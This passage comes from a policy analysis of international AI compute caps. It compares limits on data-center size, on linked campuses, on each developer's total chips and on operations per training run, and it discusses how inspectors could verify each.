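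How much this matters also depends on whether the cap is meant to bind domestic companies or rival states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies mostly obey the law and employees can report violations. For agreements between rival states, they would rather track the chips themselves, partly because training across sites lets developers use several data centers as one. They also note that over 80% of data center power went to work other than AI when they wrote, so a rule based on data centers in general would send inspectors to many places with no AI chips.

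### What recent proposals count

Proposals for international agreements mostly limit something other than the size of a site. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one. These limits also cover linked sites, because an operation counts the same wherever the chip is.

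| Work | What it would limit or monitor | How it treats linked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Operations per training run; any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Adds them together if they are networked to work on the same job |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Operations used to train a model; operations per second used to run it | Counts the model's total, regardless of location |
| Scher and Thiergart | Operations per training run, checked by tracking chips | Treats them as possible parts of one run |
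| Koopmanschap and Barten | Any combination of chips above a chosen threshold | Adds them together |

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared the enforcement methods in eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance to find undeclared facilities, not to set the limit. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five restrict the bandwidth or delay of connections between chips.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in one of the few governance papers on training across sites, distinguish company-run training from volunteer training. This matters for a cap because when Microsoft trains on two campuses, a regulator can question the company and visit two known addresses, while a volunteer network may have no company to question and no known addresses. Kryś and colleagues also stress that new training methods change where the chips can be but not how many are needed, so they expect the largest cloud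 companies to keep their lead.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that if training continues to spread out, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. It also discusses Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. This worry is much more serious for small, scattered clusters than for the networks developers are now building, in which a single campus can use as much power as a city.

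### Counting a linked network as one site

The smallest change to a facility cap would be to treat linked campuses as one facility. The difficulty is deciding which links count, since nearly all data centers are connected in some way.

Scher and colleagues count chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. They chose the bandwidth figure for very small clusters, to leave out ordinary people with home internet connections. That threshold would be far too low for deciding whether two campuses form one training site. WhiteFiber's commercial link carries more than 5,000 times as much, and an ordinary data center could exceed 25 gigabits per second just by answering users' requests.

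A higher figure, set for synchronous training, would instead leave out networks that use DiLoCo, because their sites exchange updates less often and so need less bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues that limits on networking are "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

High bandwidth doesn't prove that two campuses train together, either. Meta's links between data center regions are fast enough for synchronous training of very large models, but it trained Muse Wonder in Ohio alone. Google's long-distance network carries traffic for search and video as well as AI. A rule based on bandwidth could count all of either company's data centers as one site.

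Regulators could measure some of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a data center connects to the outside world, as evidence of what its chips have been doing. At a campus, the same equipment could show how much data went to each of the other campuses. Satellites are less useful for monitoring fiber links than for monitoring buildings. Transformer suggests that governments could easily track the construction of long fiber routes, but Microsoft bought some of the fiber in its AI WAN years before announcing the network, and an owner can raise the capacity of existing fiber by changing the equipment at each end.

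A regulator could also set the boundaries of a network in advance. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another. Each group's outside connection can carry only text, which is enough to serve users but not to exchange gradients. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors on site. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips whose hardware lets them connect only to other chips on an approved list. Both ideas would limit clusters directly but remove much of the flexibility that makes large campuses valuable to their owners.

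The third part of Scher and colleagues' definition is the most practical for companies that link campuses openly. Under it, the regulator would ask whether a developer has arranged for its campuses to work on the same job, whatever the connection speed. Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses would clearly count, since Microsoft advertises them as parts of one system. The test depends on honest declarations, so traffic records would be a useful check. It would also need a rule for reinforcement learning, in which one campus may generate attempts and send them over a fairly slow link for another to learn from.

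### Counting everything a developer uses

A cap on each developer's total computing capacity would avoid the need to decide which sites are linked. It would also rely on information that is easier to get than the location of every chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch's June 2026 data on individual sites covered only 26% of the 20.2 million.

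The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for frontier models, even counting each company's locations together. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.

However, the company that owns the chips is often not the one that trains the model. Anthropic uses chips that belong to Amazon, SpaceX and Fluidstack. A limit based on ownership would count those chips against the three owners and leave almost none counted against Anthropic. A limit based on use would require knowing the terms of every large lease. Outsiders can't supply these, since Epoch can often identify a company only as a "likely" user of a site and doesn't publish each tenant's share.

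A developer's total is also a poor guide to the size of its largest run, because most of the chips do other work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than five times the roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents that its final training runs would have needed if combined into a single 100-day run. The world's largest site had about 470,000, or about one and a half times what that run would have needed, so it was a better guide to the run's size even though it belonged to another company.

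A limit on totals would make more sense if the concern were a developer's overall power, including how many copies of a model it can run. But it would also restrict how many customers the developer could serve, so companies would probably resist it more than a limit on training.

### Counting operations per training run

A limit on the computation in each training run comes closest to what most of these agreements are meant to control. Under a site cap, a developer can double a run's computation by training for twice as long. A per-run limit counts that extra computation, and it applies equally whether the run uses one campus or ten.

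The limits on training runs in existing proposals are very low for today's sites. Colossus 2, running at a third of its peak speed, would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 17 minutes and the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> in *Keep the Future Human* in 12 days. A site would need about 175,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in 100 days, and the largest site has had more than that since February 2025. A facility cap close to the size of today's largest site would therefore allow runs far above either limit.

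The first difficulty is deciding what belongs to a run. Scher and colleagues include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and set a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of existing models. *Keep the Future Human* adds the computation of earlier stages to that of later ones, so the total for a small model trained on a larger model's output includes the training of both. Without such rules, a developer's figure would depend on where it said one run ended and the next began. The rules matter more as developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

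Training with a fixed number of operations also produces a better model each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient annually, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. Better methods would weaken a cap on site size as quickly as a cap on operations.

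The hardest problem is checking, because nobody can see a run's computation from outside. An inspector needs access to the developer's records or to the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors verify the entries, for example by repeating part of the work. The owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. With linked campuses, inspectors would have to combine the registers, because a run could exceed the limit in total while staying under it at each site.

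This kind of accounting starts from the number of chips at each campus, so inspectors would need to know the size of every large site even if the agreement set no limit on it. The size also determines how thorough they have to be. A campus with 1 million H100-equivalents provides 720 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough for about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a third of peak speed. That is less than 2% of a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but 17 times a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.
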